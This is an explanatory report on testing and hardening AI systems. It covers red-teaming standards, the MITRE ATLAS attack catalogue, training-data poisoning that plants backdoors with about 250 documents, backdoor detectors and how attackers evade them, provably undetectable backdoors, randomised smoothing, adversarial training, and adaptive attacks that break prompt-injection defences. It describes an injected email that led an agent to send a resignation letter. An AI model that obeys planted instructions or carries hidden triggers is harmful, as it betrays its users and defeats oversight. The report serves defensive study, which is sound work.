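Critics of red-teaming can point out that there is no agreed standard for a proper test. UK AISI measures results in expert hours, FAR.AI in dollars and Gray Swan in successes per attempt. Definitions of a "universal jailbreak" also differ. FAR.AI means one that succeeds on over three-quarters of the requests in an area, while UK AISI looks for one that produces forbidden answers about as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. Laws that require adversarial testing, such as the EU's AI Act, leave much of this open.

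FAR.AI has published a minimum standard, a list of known attacks that any leading model should withstand, based on defences that other developers already use. It suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI. Developers have no good excuse if their model fails, because these defences already exist. Passing is less informative than failing, and FAR.AI states that it does not certify a model as secure. Government institutes have also tried to align their methods through joint tests of agents, and an international network of them met in Seoul in 2026 to work on common practice, according to UK AISI.

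One drawback of a fixed standard is that developers can prepare for it. Dziemian and colleagues note that new attacks have easily defeated defences that once scored perfectly on fixed tests. They plan to design new scenarios for each competition, which makes the test harder to prepare for but also makes results harder to compare from year to year. A sensible buyer would want both a fixed set of attacks, to check that defences haven't got worse, and a new set, to look for unknown weaknesses.

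The second dispute is about who pays for the testing. Developers fund much of it, and a tester who hopes for another contract has a reason to test less rigorously. OpenAI built GPT-Red, ran it on its own models and published the results. Gray Swan's sponsors included companies whose models were in the competition. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta helped write the paper on the second event, and developers helped design the scenarios.

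The organisers gave the models random names so that contestants could not easily favour or target a company. Most models faced between 130 and 160 different attackers, and UK AISI and CAISI received the full data. Every model failed, which embarrassed some of the sponsors. The organisers' precautions guard against bias in the count of successes more than in the choice of scenarios. Dziemian and colleagues suspect that coding agents did relatively well because the coding scenarios resembled material from the models' safety training.

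Developers also have advantages as testers. They can see a model's internal workings, try an attack before release and fix the weakness the same day. Outside testers have less reason to be lenient, but they often have less access. Government institutes don't depend on developers for their income, but UK AISI's work with Anthropic and OpenAI is voluntary, so either company could decline. The best arrangement is probably for developers to test continuously and for someone they don't pay to check the results.

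The third complaint is secrecy. UK AISI acknowledged in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had tested more than 30 models but had until then shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. It did not name the two systems in its published comparison of ten minutes with seven hours. Zou and colleagues published success rates for named models but planned to keep the leaderboard for their collection of attacks private. Dziemian and colleagues released only 95 attacks, all of which had worked on Qwen3 but not on any closed model.

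Testers have good reasons to withhold working attacks. Criminals could use them immediately, and a developer could train a model to resist the published examples without making it safer against other attacks. Dziemian and colleagues found a reasonable compromise. They published the test software, the method and the success rates, gave each company the attacks on its own models, and gave the full set to the two governments.

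However, the reasons for keeping attacks secret don't justify withholding test results. A hospital choosing between two agents needs to know which one testers jailbroke in ten minutes, but it doesn't need the text of the jailbreak. FAR.AI named all four models it tested and held back some of its attacks, so testers can evidently publish results without disclosing every attack.

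## Checking AI systems for weaknesses

Mock attackers choose where to look, so they can leave whole parts of a system untested. In a systematic check, the checker goes through a list of known weaknesses and records whether the system could have each one, so an old model file on a forgotten server is checked as carefully as the company's newest agent. For a few weaknesses, mathematicians can prove that a specified kind of attack cannot succeed, which no number of failed attacks would prove.

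A list of weaknesses contains only those that somebody has already described. When New Zealand's NCSC (2024) released guidance written with American, Australian, Canadian and British agencies, it promised only assurances that "known vulnerabilities are mitigated". The guidance is mainly for organisations that run AI systems built by others.

### Catalogues of attacks

The best-known list is ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems from MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the government. It follows the design of ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of how intruders behave in ordinary computer networks. ATLAS groups attack techniques by the attacker's immediate aims, called "tactics". CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS* identifies two tactics with no equivalent in ATT&CK: getting access to a model, and preparing an attack on it, for instance by training a substitute model to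 practise on.

MITRE bases ATLAS on attacks observed in the real world and on realistic demonstrations by red teams and security groups. An entry is therefore good evidence that a technique works, but not that criminals use it. According to its *Updates* (2025), MITRE now grades the evidence for each technique. "Feasible", for example, means that researchers have made it work in an academic setting. A company with little time could start with the techniques that have stronger evidence.

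The MITRE ATLAS catalogue is growing quickly. In September 2025 it had 112 entries (66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques), and CyberDefenders counted about 170 in the May 2026 release. A company that had checked its systems against the September list would have missed about a third of the May entries, though some of the additions may only divide older techniques more finely. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE has moved to monthly releases and expanded its coverage of agents. MITRE is also writing software that lets defenders replay catalogued attacks on their own systems, starting with prompt injection against company chatbots.

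Digital Watch's *UK NCSC publishes framework on adversarial attacks against AI systems* summarises a shorter list from the UK's NCSC, with seven classes of attack. The list includes some that appear in every taxonomy, such as poisoning and manipulated inputs, and some that are easier to overlook, such as attacks on the hardware a model runs on and training by a malicious developer. The NCSC wants more research on these last two. It also warns that many weaknesses of machine learning need special remedies that are not yet mature or widely used, so a checker may find a problem that nobody knows how to fix properly.

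### What an organisation has, and where it came from

The first step in checking AI systems for weaknesses should be an inventory, because a company can't check a model it doesn't know it uses. Grant Thornton and Manchester Metropolitan University interviewed five organisations in insurance, banking and the media for *Cyber Security Risks to Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a study for the British government. Some were unaware of the AI in their own operations. The others recognised the risks but lacked the expertise to assess them. Five interviews are too few to show how common either problem is.

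An inventory should list every model and its version, the data used to train it, the documents it retrieves, the tools it can use and the accounts it can access. It should record the connections between these components as carefully as the components themselves. Cline's bug-sorting agent would have looked harmless on a list of models, because the danger came from the files it shared with another job.

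The next step is to establish where each model and dataset came from. A company can check whether its copy of a model matches the one the developer published by comparing their cryptographic hashes, which are short numbers computed from the files. Changing a single weight changes the hash. A digital signature also shows who published the model. But both checks will still pass if the developer was dishonest or unknowingly trained the model on poisoned data.

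Model files need scanning too. Some file formats can hold program code as well as weights, and the computer runs that code when it loads the model. A downloaded model can therefore infect a machine before anyone uses it. Scanners look for such code, and safer formats store only the numbers. The libraries, plug-ins and servers around the model are conventional software, so conventional scanners can check them against published lists of flaws. None of these scans will find a backdoor in the weights, because the weights of a backdoored model are also just numbers.

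### How few documents a backdoor needs

Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested whether a huge training set dilutes a small amount of poisoned data. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), they trained 72 language models from scratch, each with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

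The poisoning attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on every size of model, although the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's. Success therefore depended hardly at all on the poisoned documents' share of the data, so an attacker who can place 250 pages on the web doesn't need to place more when a developer collects more data.

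This makes inspection by sampling almost useless. The largest model was trained on 260 billion tokens, or about 155 million documents if the clean ones were about as long as the poisoned ones, which averaged 1,680 tokens. An inspector who read 10,000 documents chosen at random would have less than a 2 per cent chance of finding any of the 250 poisoned ones. Automatic filters can read every document and would probably catch gibberish, but an attacker could write poison that reads like normal text.

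The experiment is a limited guide to real attacks, because producing gibberish is a nuisance rather than a danger and the models were much smaller than today's leading systems. But Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in a more harmful attack. They poisoned the later training that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, and the model then complied with such requests if the trigger was present. In another experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German. How quickly it weakened depended on how the researchers had spread the poison through the training data, and they couldn't explain why.

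### Searching a finished model for backdoors

Most organisations that use a model never see its training data, so they need a way to examine the model itself. The largest public effort to develop one was TrojAI, a programme started in 2020 by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the American intelligence agencies. Research teams built detectors, and evaluators tested them on models the teams had not seen. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), describes two main approaches.

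Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast, and it works best on small models when the checker has a reference set of models to compare them with. In large models, the traces of a backdoor become too faint to stand out. Trigger inversion starts from a bad behaviour and searches for an input that triggers it. It takes far more computing, but Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in the programme's tests, especially as models grew.

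The teams also found that models can develop something like a backdoor without any attacker. For example, a model trained on pictures of cows in fields may learn to associate grass with cows, and anyone who discovers this shortcut can exploit it. A detector can therefore flag a model that nobody has sabotaged, though the owner has reason to fix the flaw either way.

The programme found that a detector for image models often failed on language models, and adapting it took a lot of work. It found no reliable way to remove a backdoor without damaging the model's normal performance, and after an attempted repair the owner could not be sure that the model was clean. Reese and colleagues call the traditional methods obsolete for large language models, because there are too many possible inputs to search and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation. They recommend combining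 checks on data and model origins with filtering, monitoring and testing by a dedicated red team.

Newer scanners are designed for language models. Microsoft (2026) released research on detecting backdoors in models whose weights are public, as groundwork for a practical scanner. The method, called Trigger in the Haystack, relies on models' tendency to memorise training text. It has the suspect model generate text without a prompt, in the hope that fragments of the poisoned training examples will appear.

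*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested that premise on a model with a backdoor involving an obsession with Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model generated, only one related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The case was hard for the scanner because the trigger was a style of writing, not a fixed phrase that the model could memorise. The researchers who ran the test also have a rival detector, but the result still supports TrojAI's warning about abstract triggers.

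Weight analysis has also improved. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a statistic, computed from a suspect model's weights, that ranks every token in the model's vocabulary as a possible part of the trigger. The method needs no examples of backdoored models. On two small language models, it ranked a correct token first for all 14 ordinary backdoors. Khilar then trained eight models with a penalty designed to defeat the statistic. The trigger still ranked first in some part of each model, but other tokens ranked higher overall. An attacker who knows about the method can therefore evade it, and nobody has shown that it works on models hundreds of times larger.

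After a scanner finds the trigger, the owner still has to disable the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) studied models that switched from English to French or German when their input contained a trigger. Some internal signals reliably showed that the trigger was present, but switching them off rarely stopped the change of language. Suppressing other signals, further along the model's main internal pathway, sometimes did. Signals that reveal a trigger may therefore be useless for disabling the backdoor.

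### Backdoors that no efficient search can find

Better scanners may not solve the problem even in principle. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for deciding on loans. The company could secretly build in a backdoor that gets any application approved when a few unimportant-looking digits are changed, such as the last digits of the amount, and then sell this service to applicants. The bank would test the model on ordinary applications and find it accurate.

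Goldwasser and colleagues prove that such a backdoor can be undetectable in two settings. In the first, the bank has only black-box access to the model. The dishonest company adds a component that treats part of each application as a digital signature and reverses the decision if the signature is valid. Only someone with the secret key can produce a valid signature, so an outsider has no practical way to find even one application on which the backdoored model and an honest one would disagree. This construction works for any classifier and is as secure as the signature scheme.

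When the bank has white-box access, the theorem covers only networks with a single hidden layer and certain simple models that start from randomly chosen features. The dishonest company follows the agreed training method and uses the agreed data, but chooses the "random" numbers so that they contain a secret pattern. A test that could reliably tell this model from one trained honestly would solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve. That belief is unproven, although modern cryptography depends on similar ones.

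The white-box theorem doesn't cover large language models, and both results assume a malicious trainer. Someone who plants 250 pages on the web has much less control. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that this attacker can't hide a backdoor so well. If a training procedure can teach a model the rule for recognising triggers from labelled examples, a defender with as many examples can run the same procedure and learn the rule too. A rule that is too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard for the attacker to install by poisoning.

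Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. With a simple secret rule, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction of the rule improved together. With a rule based on a hard cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance. The theorem is less reassuring in practice, because the defender must already have examples of inputs that do and do not set off the backdoor, and a company that does not know whether its model contains a backdoor has no such examples. The result concerns reconstructing the rule of a known backdoor and does not show whether anyone would notice the backdoor in the first place.

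A company that can't detect a backdoor can still check how the model was made. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a trainer could prove mathematically that it followed the agreed procedure, as long as it did not choose the random numbers used in training alone. Such proofs take considerably more computing than the training itself. They are also little help when the customer is paying for the trainer's expertise and could not have specified the procedure.

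### Proving that small changes cannot succeed

Randomised smoothing offers a guarantee that doesn't depend on finding the weakness. Others had proposed the method earlier, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out exactly how much protection it gives. It turns any classifier into a new one that small changes to the input provably cannot fool:

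1. Make many copies of the picture and add random noise to each. The noise on every pixel value comes from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation s.
2. Have the original classifier label every copy.
3. Give the most common label as the answer.

Suppose that the classifier gives a noisy copy the most common label with probability at least pA, and any other label with probability at most pB. Then no change to the picture smaller than R can alter the answer, where

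R = (s/2) × (F(pA) − F(pB)).

F is the inverse of the normal distribution function. F(0.9) is about 1.28, because 90 per cent of a bell curve lies below a point 1.28 standard deviations above its middle, and F(0.1) is about −1.28. With s = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the certified radius is

R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64.

R is a distance. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all the pixel values. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a change of size 0.64 could alter 1,000 pixel values by about 0.02 each, or five of the 256 grey levels.

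In the proof, a small change to the picture moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds mostly overlap, which limits how far the classifier's votes can shift. Cohen and colleagues identify the worst possible classifier, one whose boundary between the two labels runs at right angles to the attacker's change. In the example, a change of size 0.3 would cut this classifier's share of votes for the correct label from 90 to about 75 per cent. At a size of 0.64, the share would fall to 50 per cent and the answer could flip. Cohen and colleagues also prove that nobody could certify a larger radius from the same probabilities alone.

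The guarantee covers every change within the radius, including changes made by attack methods not yet invented, and it holds even if the attacker knows everything about the system. It applies to any original classifier, even one with a backdoor, as long as the user adds the noise and the trigger changes the picture by less than R. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a similar remedy and warn that a dishonest trainer who knows how much noise the user will add can build a backdoor whose trigger is a larger change.

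The method makes the network much less accurate. Cohen and colleagues tested it on 500 pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories. An ordinary network of the type they used gets about three-quarters of such pictures right.

| Size of change | Noise level s | Correct on unaltered pictures | Correct, with a guarantee at this size |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
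| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

More noise allows a larger radius but destroys more of the picture. Certification is also slow. The classifier's true probabilities are unknown, so Cohen and colleagues estimated them from 100,000 noisy copies of each picture. This took 110 seconds per picture and left at most a 0.1 per cent chance of a false certificate. Giving an answer without a certificate took only 100 copies and 0.15 seconds, but the program gave no answer 12 per cent of the time. An attacker can make this happen more often, and for a driverless car approaching a junction, no answer may be as bad as a wrong one.

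A certificate shows that the answer is stable, but the answer may still be wrong, and the certificate does not cover changes beyond the radius. In the earlier example of a linear classifier, the attacker altered each input by 0.01. With 1,000 inputs, that change has a size of 0.32, which is inside the radius of 0.64, but with 100,000 inputs its size is 3.2. A sticker that alters just 1,000 pixel values by 0.5 each makes a change of size 16, approximately.

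Randomized smoothing doesn't fit prompt injection at all. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) generalises the method to other kinds of noise and even to protection against tampering with training labels, but every version needs a measure of distance and a limit on how far the attacker can go. Someone who sends an agent an email can write the entire message, so no such limit exists. A researcher could define distance as the number of altered words and certify an agent against changes to three of them. That guarantee would be true, but it wouldn't cover an attacker who adds a paragraph.

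Votes are also harder to count for an agent than for a classifier, which chooses from a fixed set of labels, because an agent may write a different reply or take different steps each time. Random noise would corrupt the user's own request too. Changing one word in "do not delete the backup" can reverse its meaning, and the agent ought to respond differently to the changed request. The strongest guarantees against injection therefore come from restricting what an agent can do, as CaMeL does, rather than from smoothing what it reads.

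### Monitoring and disclosure after release

Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023) point out in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* that some companies continually retrain their models on new data, so weaknesses can appear and disappear between versions. Even if a system passed every check at release, its owner has to repeat the checks after updates and monitor it in use. Monitoring can limit the damage from a backdoor that no scanner found, but only after the trigger has appeared at least once.

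When outsiders find a flaw in ordinary software, they usually report it privately to the maker, wait for a patch and then publish. The CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) programme gives each publicly disclosed flaw an identifier, so that everyone can refer to it in the same way and scanners can look for it. This works well when a flaw affects certain versions of a product and a patch removes it.

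Musser and colleagues, reporting on a workshop of security experts, lawyers and officials, note that fixing a weakness in an AI model may require expensive retraining, which can make the model worse at its normal work, and that some weaknesses can't be fixed at all. Companies may therefore keep running systems with known weaknesses. If customers have adapted a model to their own needs, an attack that works on one version may fail on another. People can also disagree about what counts as a vulnerability. For example, sunglasses may confuse a face-recognition system whether the person wears them to evade it or to block the sun.

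Cattell and Ghosh (2024) argue that a report about a model must be statistically valid, a requirement that seldom applies to reports about ordinary software. Suppose a planted instruction works 2 per cent of the time. An engineer who tries it 20 times has a 67 per cent chance of seeing it fail every time, and may reject a true report. A report should therefore state the model's exact version, the number of attempts and the number of successes.

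Minutes of the CVE Board describe a draft guide to when AI flaws should receive CVE identifiers, with prompt injection and unsafe loading of model files among its subjects. The working group behind the guide emphasised that most problems arise in the applications built around models, not in the models themselves. EchoLeak, for example, has an identifier because it was a flaw in one product and Microsoft could fix it, whereas the underlying tendency of language models to follow planted instructions is not tied to a product version and has no patch.

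The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a related list, may suit such tendencies better because it describes types of weakness instead of individual flaws. Cisco has introduced the list's first entries for AI. According to Cybersecurity Dive's *CVE Program eyes automation and globalization to weather AI ‘vulnpocalypse’*, OpenAI and Anthropic have received temporary authority from CVE to assign identifiers to flaws that their models discover in certain software. That should speed up the reporting of flaws in ordinary programs, but it doesn't improve how weaknesses in the models themselves are recorded.

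## Immunising models by training them on attacks

A developer who learns of a successful attack can add it to the model's training, so that the model learns to resist it. This is called adversarial training, or immunisation. It changes the model, so it can help where there is no faulty line of code to patch. But developers can train only on the attacks they have, and they also need protection from attacks nobody has tried yet.

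### Finding the worst change, then correcting for it

Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its average error on a set of examples. Adversarial training first makes each example as hard as the rules allow. Cranko, Menon and colleagues (2018), in *Monge blunts Bayes*, give the standard formula, which comes from a 2017 paper by Aleksander Madry and co-workers. In simpler notation, the developer looks for the weights w that minimise

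the average over all examples (x, y) of [ max over |d| ≤ e of L(w, x + d, y) ].

Here x is a picture, y is its correct label, and d is the attacker's change to the picture. L is the loss, which measures how wrong the model's answer is. No pixel value may change by more than e, the attacker's budget. In the part in brackets, the attacker looks for the permitted change that causes the largest error. The developer looks for weights that keep the error small even under that change.

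Nobody can solve the attacker's problem exactly for a large network. Madry and co-workers approximated the solution with projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps where the fast gradient sign method takes one. For each training picture, the computer does the following:

1. Start from a randomly altered copy of the picture, within the budget.
2. Calculate the gradient, which shows for each pixel value whether raising it would increase or reduce the error.
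3. Move every pixel value by a small fixed step in the direction that increases the error.
4. If a pixel value is now more than e from its original value, move it back to the limit. This is the "projection".
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, then adjust the model's weights to reduce the error on the final altered picture.

Take a budget of 0.03 and a step of 0.01, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. One step might change two pixel values like this:

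| | Original | Before the step | Gradient | After the step | After projection |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First pixel value | 0.500 | 0.525 | +2.3 | 0.535 | 0.530 |
| Second pixel value | 0.200 | 0.190 | −0.4 | 0.180 | 0.180 |

The direction of each change depends only on the sign of the gradient. The first value overshoots its upper limit of 0.530, so the computer moves it back to that limit. The second has not passed its lower limit of 0.170, so it keeps its new value. The loss rises by roughly 2.3 × 0.005 + 0.4 × 0.010 ≈ 0.016. That is a small increase, but even a tiny colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 such values, and each can add to the loss.

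Each of these steps takes about as much computing as an update in ordinary training, because both require running the network forwards and backwards. Madry and co-workers used seven steps per picture when they trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of photographs in ten categories. With the final weight update, training took about eight times as much computing as usual.

### How much protection it gives an image classifier

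Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that a model still classifies correctly after an attacker alters them within the budget. On CIFAR-10, the usual budget is 8 of the 255 steps between black and white. Madry and co-workers' larger network classified about 87 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly and 46 per cent of attacked ones. An ordinarily trained network of the same design classified 95 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly, but almost none of the attacked ones.

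RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests defences with a fixed group of white-box and black-box attacks called AutoAttack, so that researchers can't make a defence look better by choosing a weak attack. In a copy of its table published by the security researcher Nicholas Carlini, the top model, from 2023, classifies 93.27 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly and 71.07 per cent under attack (its robust accuracy). An attacker could therefore make the model misclassify almost a quarter of the pictures it would otherwise get right. The best ordinary models get more than 99 per cent of unaltered pictures right, so the immunised model makes at least six times as many mistakes when nobody is attacking it.

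Progress since then has been slow. In 2024 Brian Bartoldson and co-workers reached a robust accuracy of about 74 per cent. They also studied how robust accuracy grows with model size and the amount of data, and predicted that it would level off near 90 per cent, partly because some permitted changes alter such small pictures so much that people misjudge them too.

Training also takes more computing than it used to. The 2023 model trained on 50 million artificial pictures as well as CIFAR-10's 50,000. This need not take a thousand times as much computing, because training can use each artificial picture far fewer times, but it is still a lot for sorting tiny photographs into ten categories. Robust accuracy also measures only how well a model resists the attacks in AutoAttack, and a different attack might fool it more often. A certificate from randomised smoothing, by contrast, covers every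 change within its radius.

### What the "vaccine" paper proved

CSIRO based its 2019 announcement of a "vaccine" for machine learning on *Monge blunts Bayes*, by Cranko and colleagues. A week later, Donnellan (2019) called the techniques "world-first" on the agency's website and said they effectively inoculate models. Yet the paper describes the model of Madry and co-workers as already popular. Its subtitle is "Hardness Results for Adversarial Training", and its main theorem concerns when the attacker wins.

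The theorem compares a trained classifier with a "blunt" one that ignores the picture and gives each of two categories a probability of 50 per cent. The attacker wins if even the best available classifier, trained on altered pictures, does hardly better than the blunt one. Cranko and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the attacker can make the two categories similar enough. The result holds for many ways of measuring error, and neither a better learning algorithm nor more computing power can change it.

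Optimal transport, a theory that goes back to the French mathematician Gaspard Monge, measures how alike the two categories are. If the pictures in each category were a heap of sand, the transport cost would be the least work needed to move one heap onto the other. An attacker who alters the pictures so that this cost falls below a certain limit defeats every classifier whose output changes only gradually when its input changes. Developers often give classifiers this property to make them harder to attack.

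Another theorem shows that, for a family of classifiers called kernel machines, an attacker too weak to do this in one step can become a strong one by applying the same change repeatedly. If each application shrinks the distances between pictures by at least 10 per cent, cutting the transport cost to a hundredth takes at most (1/0.1) × ln 100 ≈ 46 applications.

The evidence that training on such attacks protects a model comes from what Cranko and colleagues call toy experiments. The main experiment trained a simple classifier to tell handwritten ones from threes, using 100 pictures of each at 8 by 8 pixels. The table gives the attacker's strength as its budget divided by the distance between the average picture of a one and the average picture of a three. The other columns give the loss, so lower is better.

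| Attacker's strength | Altered digits, ordinary training | Altered digits, immunised | Clean digits, ordinary training | Clean digits, immunised |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.20 |

Against the two weaker attackers, immunisation at least halved the loss on altered digits and even improved the results on clean ones. The immunised classifier did worse than the ordinary one on digits altered by the two stronger attackers. The test was severe, because a strong attacker turns a 1 into something close to a real 3, but the results do not support CSIRO's statement that the techniques can "withstand very strong attacks".

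### Does the protection extend to new attacks?

A vaccine often protects against the strain it was made from and much less against others, and adversarial training is similar. The formula covers only changes of up to e to each pixel value, so it does not cover an attacker who rotates the picture, puts a sticker on the sign or changes pixel values by more than e. The comparison also makes the defence look stronger than it is, because a virus mutates at random, while a human attacker can study the defence and design an attack to get past it.

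In 2019, Daniel Kang, Yi Sun and co-workers trained image classifiers on one type of attack and tested them on others, using 32 attacks of five types, including one that stretches the picture. Training against one type did not always protect against another, and sometimes made the model more vulnerable to it. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, the same group added new attacks, such as simulated fog and snow, and found that existing defences gave little protection against attacks left out of training.

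A defence can also look strong because it was tested with a badly chosen attack. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on what they called obfuscated gradients. For example, a defence might round every pixel value to one of a few levels before passing the image to the model. A tiny change to a pixel then usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero and projected gradient descent has no direction to follow. Harmful changes still exist, and an attacker can find them by using a smooth approximation of the rounding when calculating the gradient. With methods like this, the researchers broke six of the seven defences completely and the seventh partly.

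Madry and co-workers' adversarial training was one of the two defences that did not depend on obfuscated gradients, and the claims made for it held up. This seems to be because each training update uses a new attack computed against the current model, so resisting a fixed list of attacks is not enough.

### Language models against determined attackers

For a language model, the attacker's problem is much harder to write down, because planted text has no natural limit like e. Gradients are also a poor guide, because replacing one word can change the model's response unpredictably. Developers have therefore usually collected attacks beforehand and trained the model on them.

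In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. For most of these defences, the reported attack success rate had been near zero. The researchers used adaptive attacks, which are adjusted to the defence, and chose for each defence the one they thought most likely to beat it. The success rate rose above 90 per cent for most of the defences.

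Three of the 12 defences trained the model on attacks. Meta-SecAlign had reported that a standard set of injections succeeded 2 per cent of the time on AgentDojo, the simulated office and bank that CAISI also used, but an automated search for better injections succeeded 96 per cent of the time. StruQ, which trains a model to keep instructions apart from data, failed in every case tested. Circuit Breakers, a defence against jailbreaks, failed on all the harmful requests in its test. Most of the successful injections imitated messages from the system's developer, which suggests that the models had learned to recognise certain attacks without learning whose instructions to follow.

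Other kinds of defence did no better. The success rate of attacks on two methods that rearrange or mark the text in the prompt rose from as low as 1 per cent to over 95 per cent. The most resistant of four attack-detection filters let 71 per cent of attacks through. According to Nasr and colleagues, work on image classifiers shows that training on weak or precomputed attacks fails quickly. They say that only training that generates new attacks as it goes has given meaningful protection, and only against the kinds of attack it used. Cranko and colleagues used precomputed attacks in their digit experiment, generating the altered digits once, before training began.

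Nasr and colleagues gave the attackers plenty of computing and, in the tests of filters, access to the filter's confidence scores. A defender of these methods could object that these advantages were unrealistic. The researchers state that they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, and did not study how hard it was. A rate of 96 per cent therefore doesn't measure how much an attack costs, and a defence that forces a criminal to spend a day and a thousand dollars on each victim has some value. But in an online contest, more than 500 human participants collectively broke every scenario in a selected group, while the automated search broke 69 per cent of them.

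### Find, retrain, release

A developer can keep a collection of attacks from going out of date by adding new ones. OpenAI does this for the agent in ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser whose agent can read pages, click and type for the user. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 22 December 2025) describes the method. An automated attacker, trained by reinforcement learning, looks for prompt injections that work on the current agent. OpenAI then retrains the agent on them, releases the new version to users and runs the attacker against that version.

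ITPro quotes OpenAI as prioritising attacks "where the target agents currently fail". This is the loop of Madry and co-workers on a larger scale. Each version of the agent faces a new round of attacks, generated by a language model instead of with the gradient. After discovering a new class of injection, OpenAI also tightened the safeguards around the model in its December update, according to TechInformed.

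In one of OpenAI's tests, the automated attacker put a malicious email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email while going through the inbox and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead. eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas* reports that OpenAI trained the updated agent directly against attacks like this one.

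The developer has early access to the model, can see inside it, and can spend far more on computing than most criminals. If its attacker finds a weakness first, users never face it. But the cycle protects only against the attacks that this attacker finds, and an outsider with a different approach may find others. OpenAI accepts that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025) linked this admission to doubts about whether agents can ever work safely on the open web.

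The cycle also makes progress hard to measure. GPT-Red's low success rate against GPT-5.6, for example, shows only that training on GPT-Red's attacks worked against GPT-Red. To measure how well a model resists other attackers, testers need held-out attacks, which the developer keeps out of training.

### Why a larger collection of attacks can teach less

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether attack programs that find more successful attacks are also better for immunising models. It compared two published programs, RL-Hammer and PISmith. Both attacked the same small language model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. RL-Hammer hijacked the model on a third of the tasks and collected 4,282 working attacks. PISmith succeeded on more than two-thirds and collected 7,132.

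The researchers retrained a copy of the model on each collection. They then tested the copies on 40 tasks from AgentDojo with three attacks that neither copy had met in training. One attack used a fixed set of injections. The other two rewrote their injections after each failure, for up to about 250 attempts per task. They also repeated the experiment with a second model, Llama-8B, and with two retraining methods. In reinforcement learning, the agent earns a reward for finishing the user's task without carrying out the attacker's. In the other method, here called imitation, the agent copies recordings of correct behaviour.

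The table gives the number of tasks, out of 40, on which the most successful of the three attacks hijacked the agent. The last column covers attacks collected by the researchers' own program, PIPETTE.

| Model and retraining method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 | 5 | 1 |
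| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-8B, imitation | 6 | 8 | 2 |

The larger collection, from PISmith, produced the more vulnerable agent in three of the four comparisons, but only the first gap, of eight tasks, is large. By a standard statistical test (Fisher's exact test), a gap of at least that size would occur about one time in ten even if the two collections were equally good. That figure is rough because the test assumes two separate samples, and both agents faced the same 40 tasks. The other three gaps are one or two tasks each and could easily be chance. The results are therefore weak evidence that PISmith's collection was worse, but better evidence that its 2,850 extra attacks brought no visible benefit.

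The 40 tasks were also unusually hard to defend, because He and colleagues chose ones on which simple attacks had already succeeded against an unprotected Qwen3-4B. The attack success rate on ordinary tasks would probably be lower than 19 out of 40.

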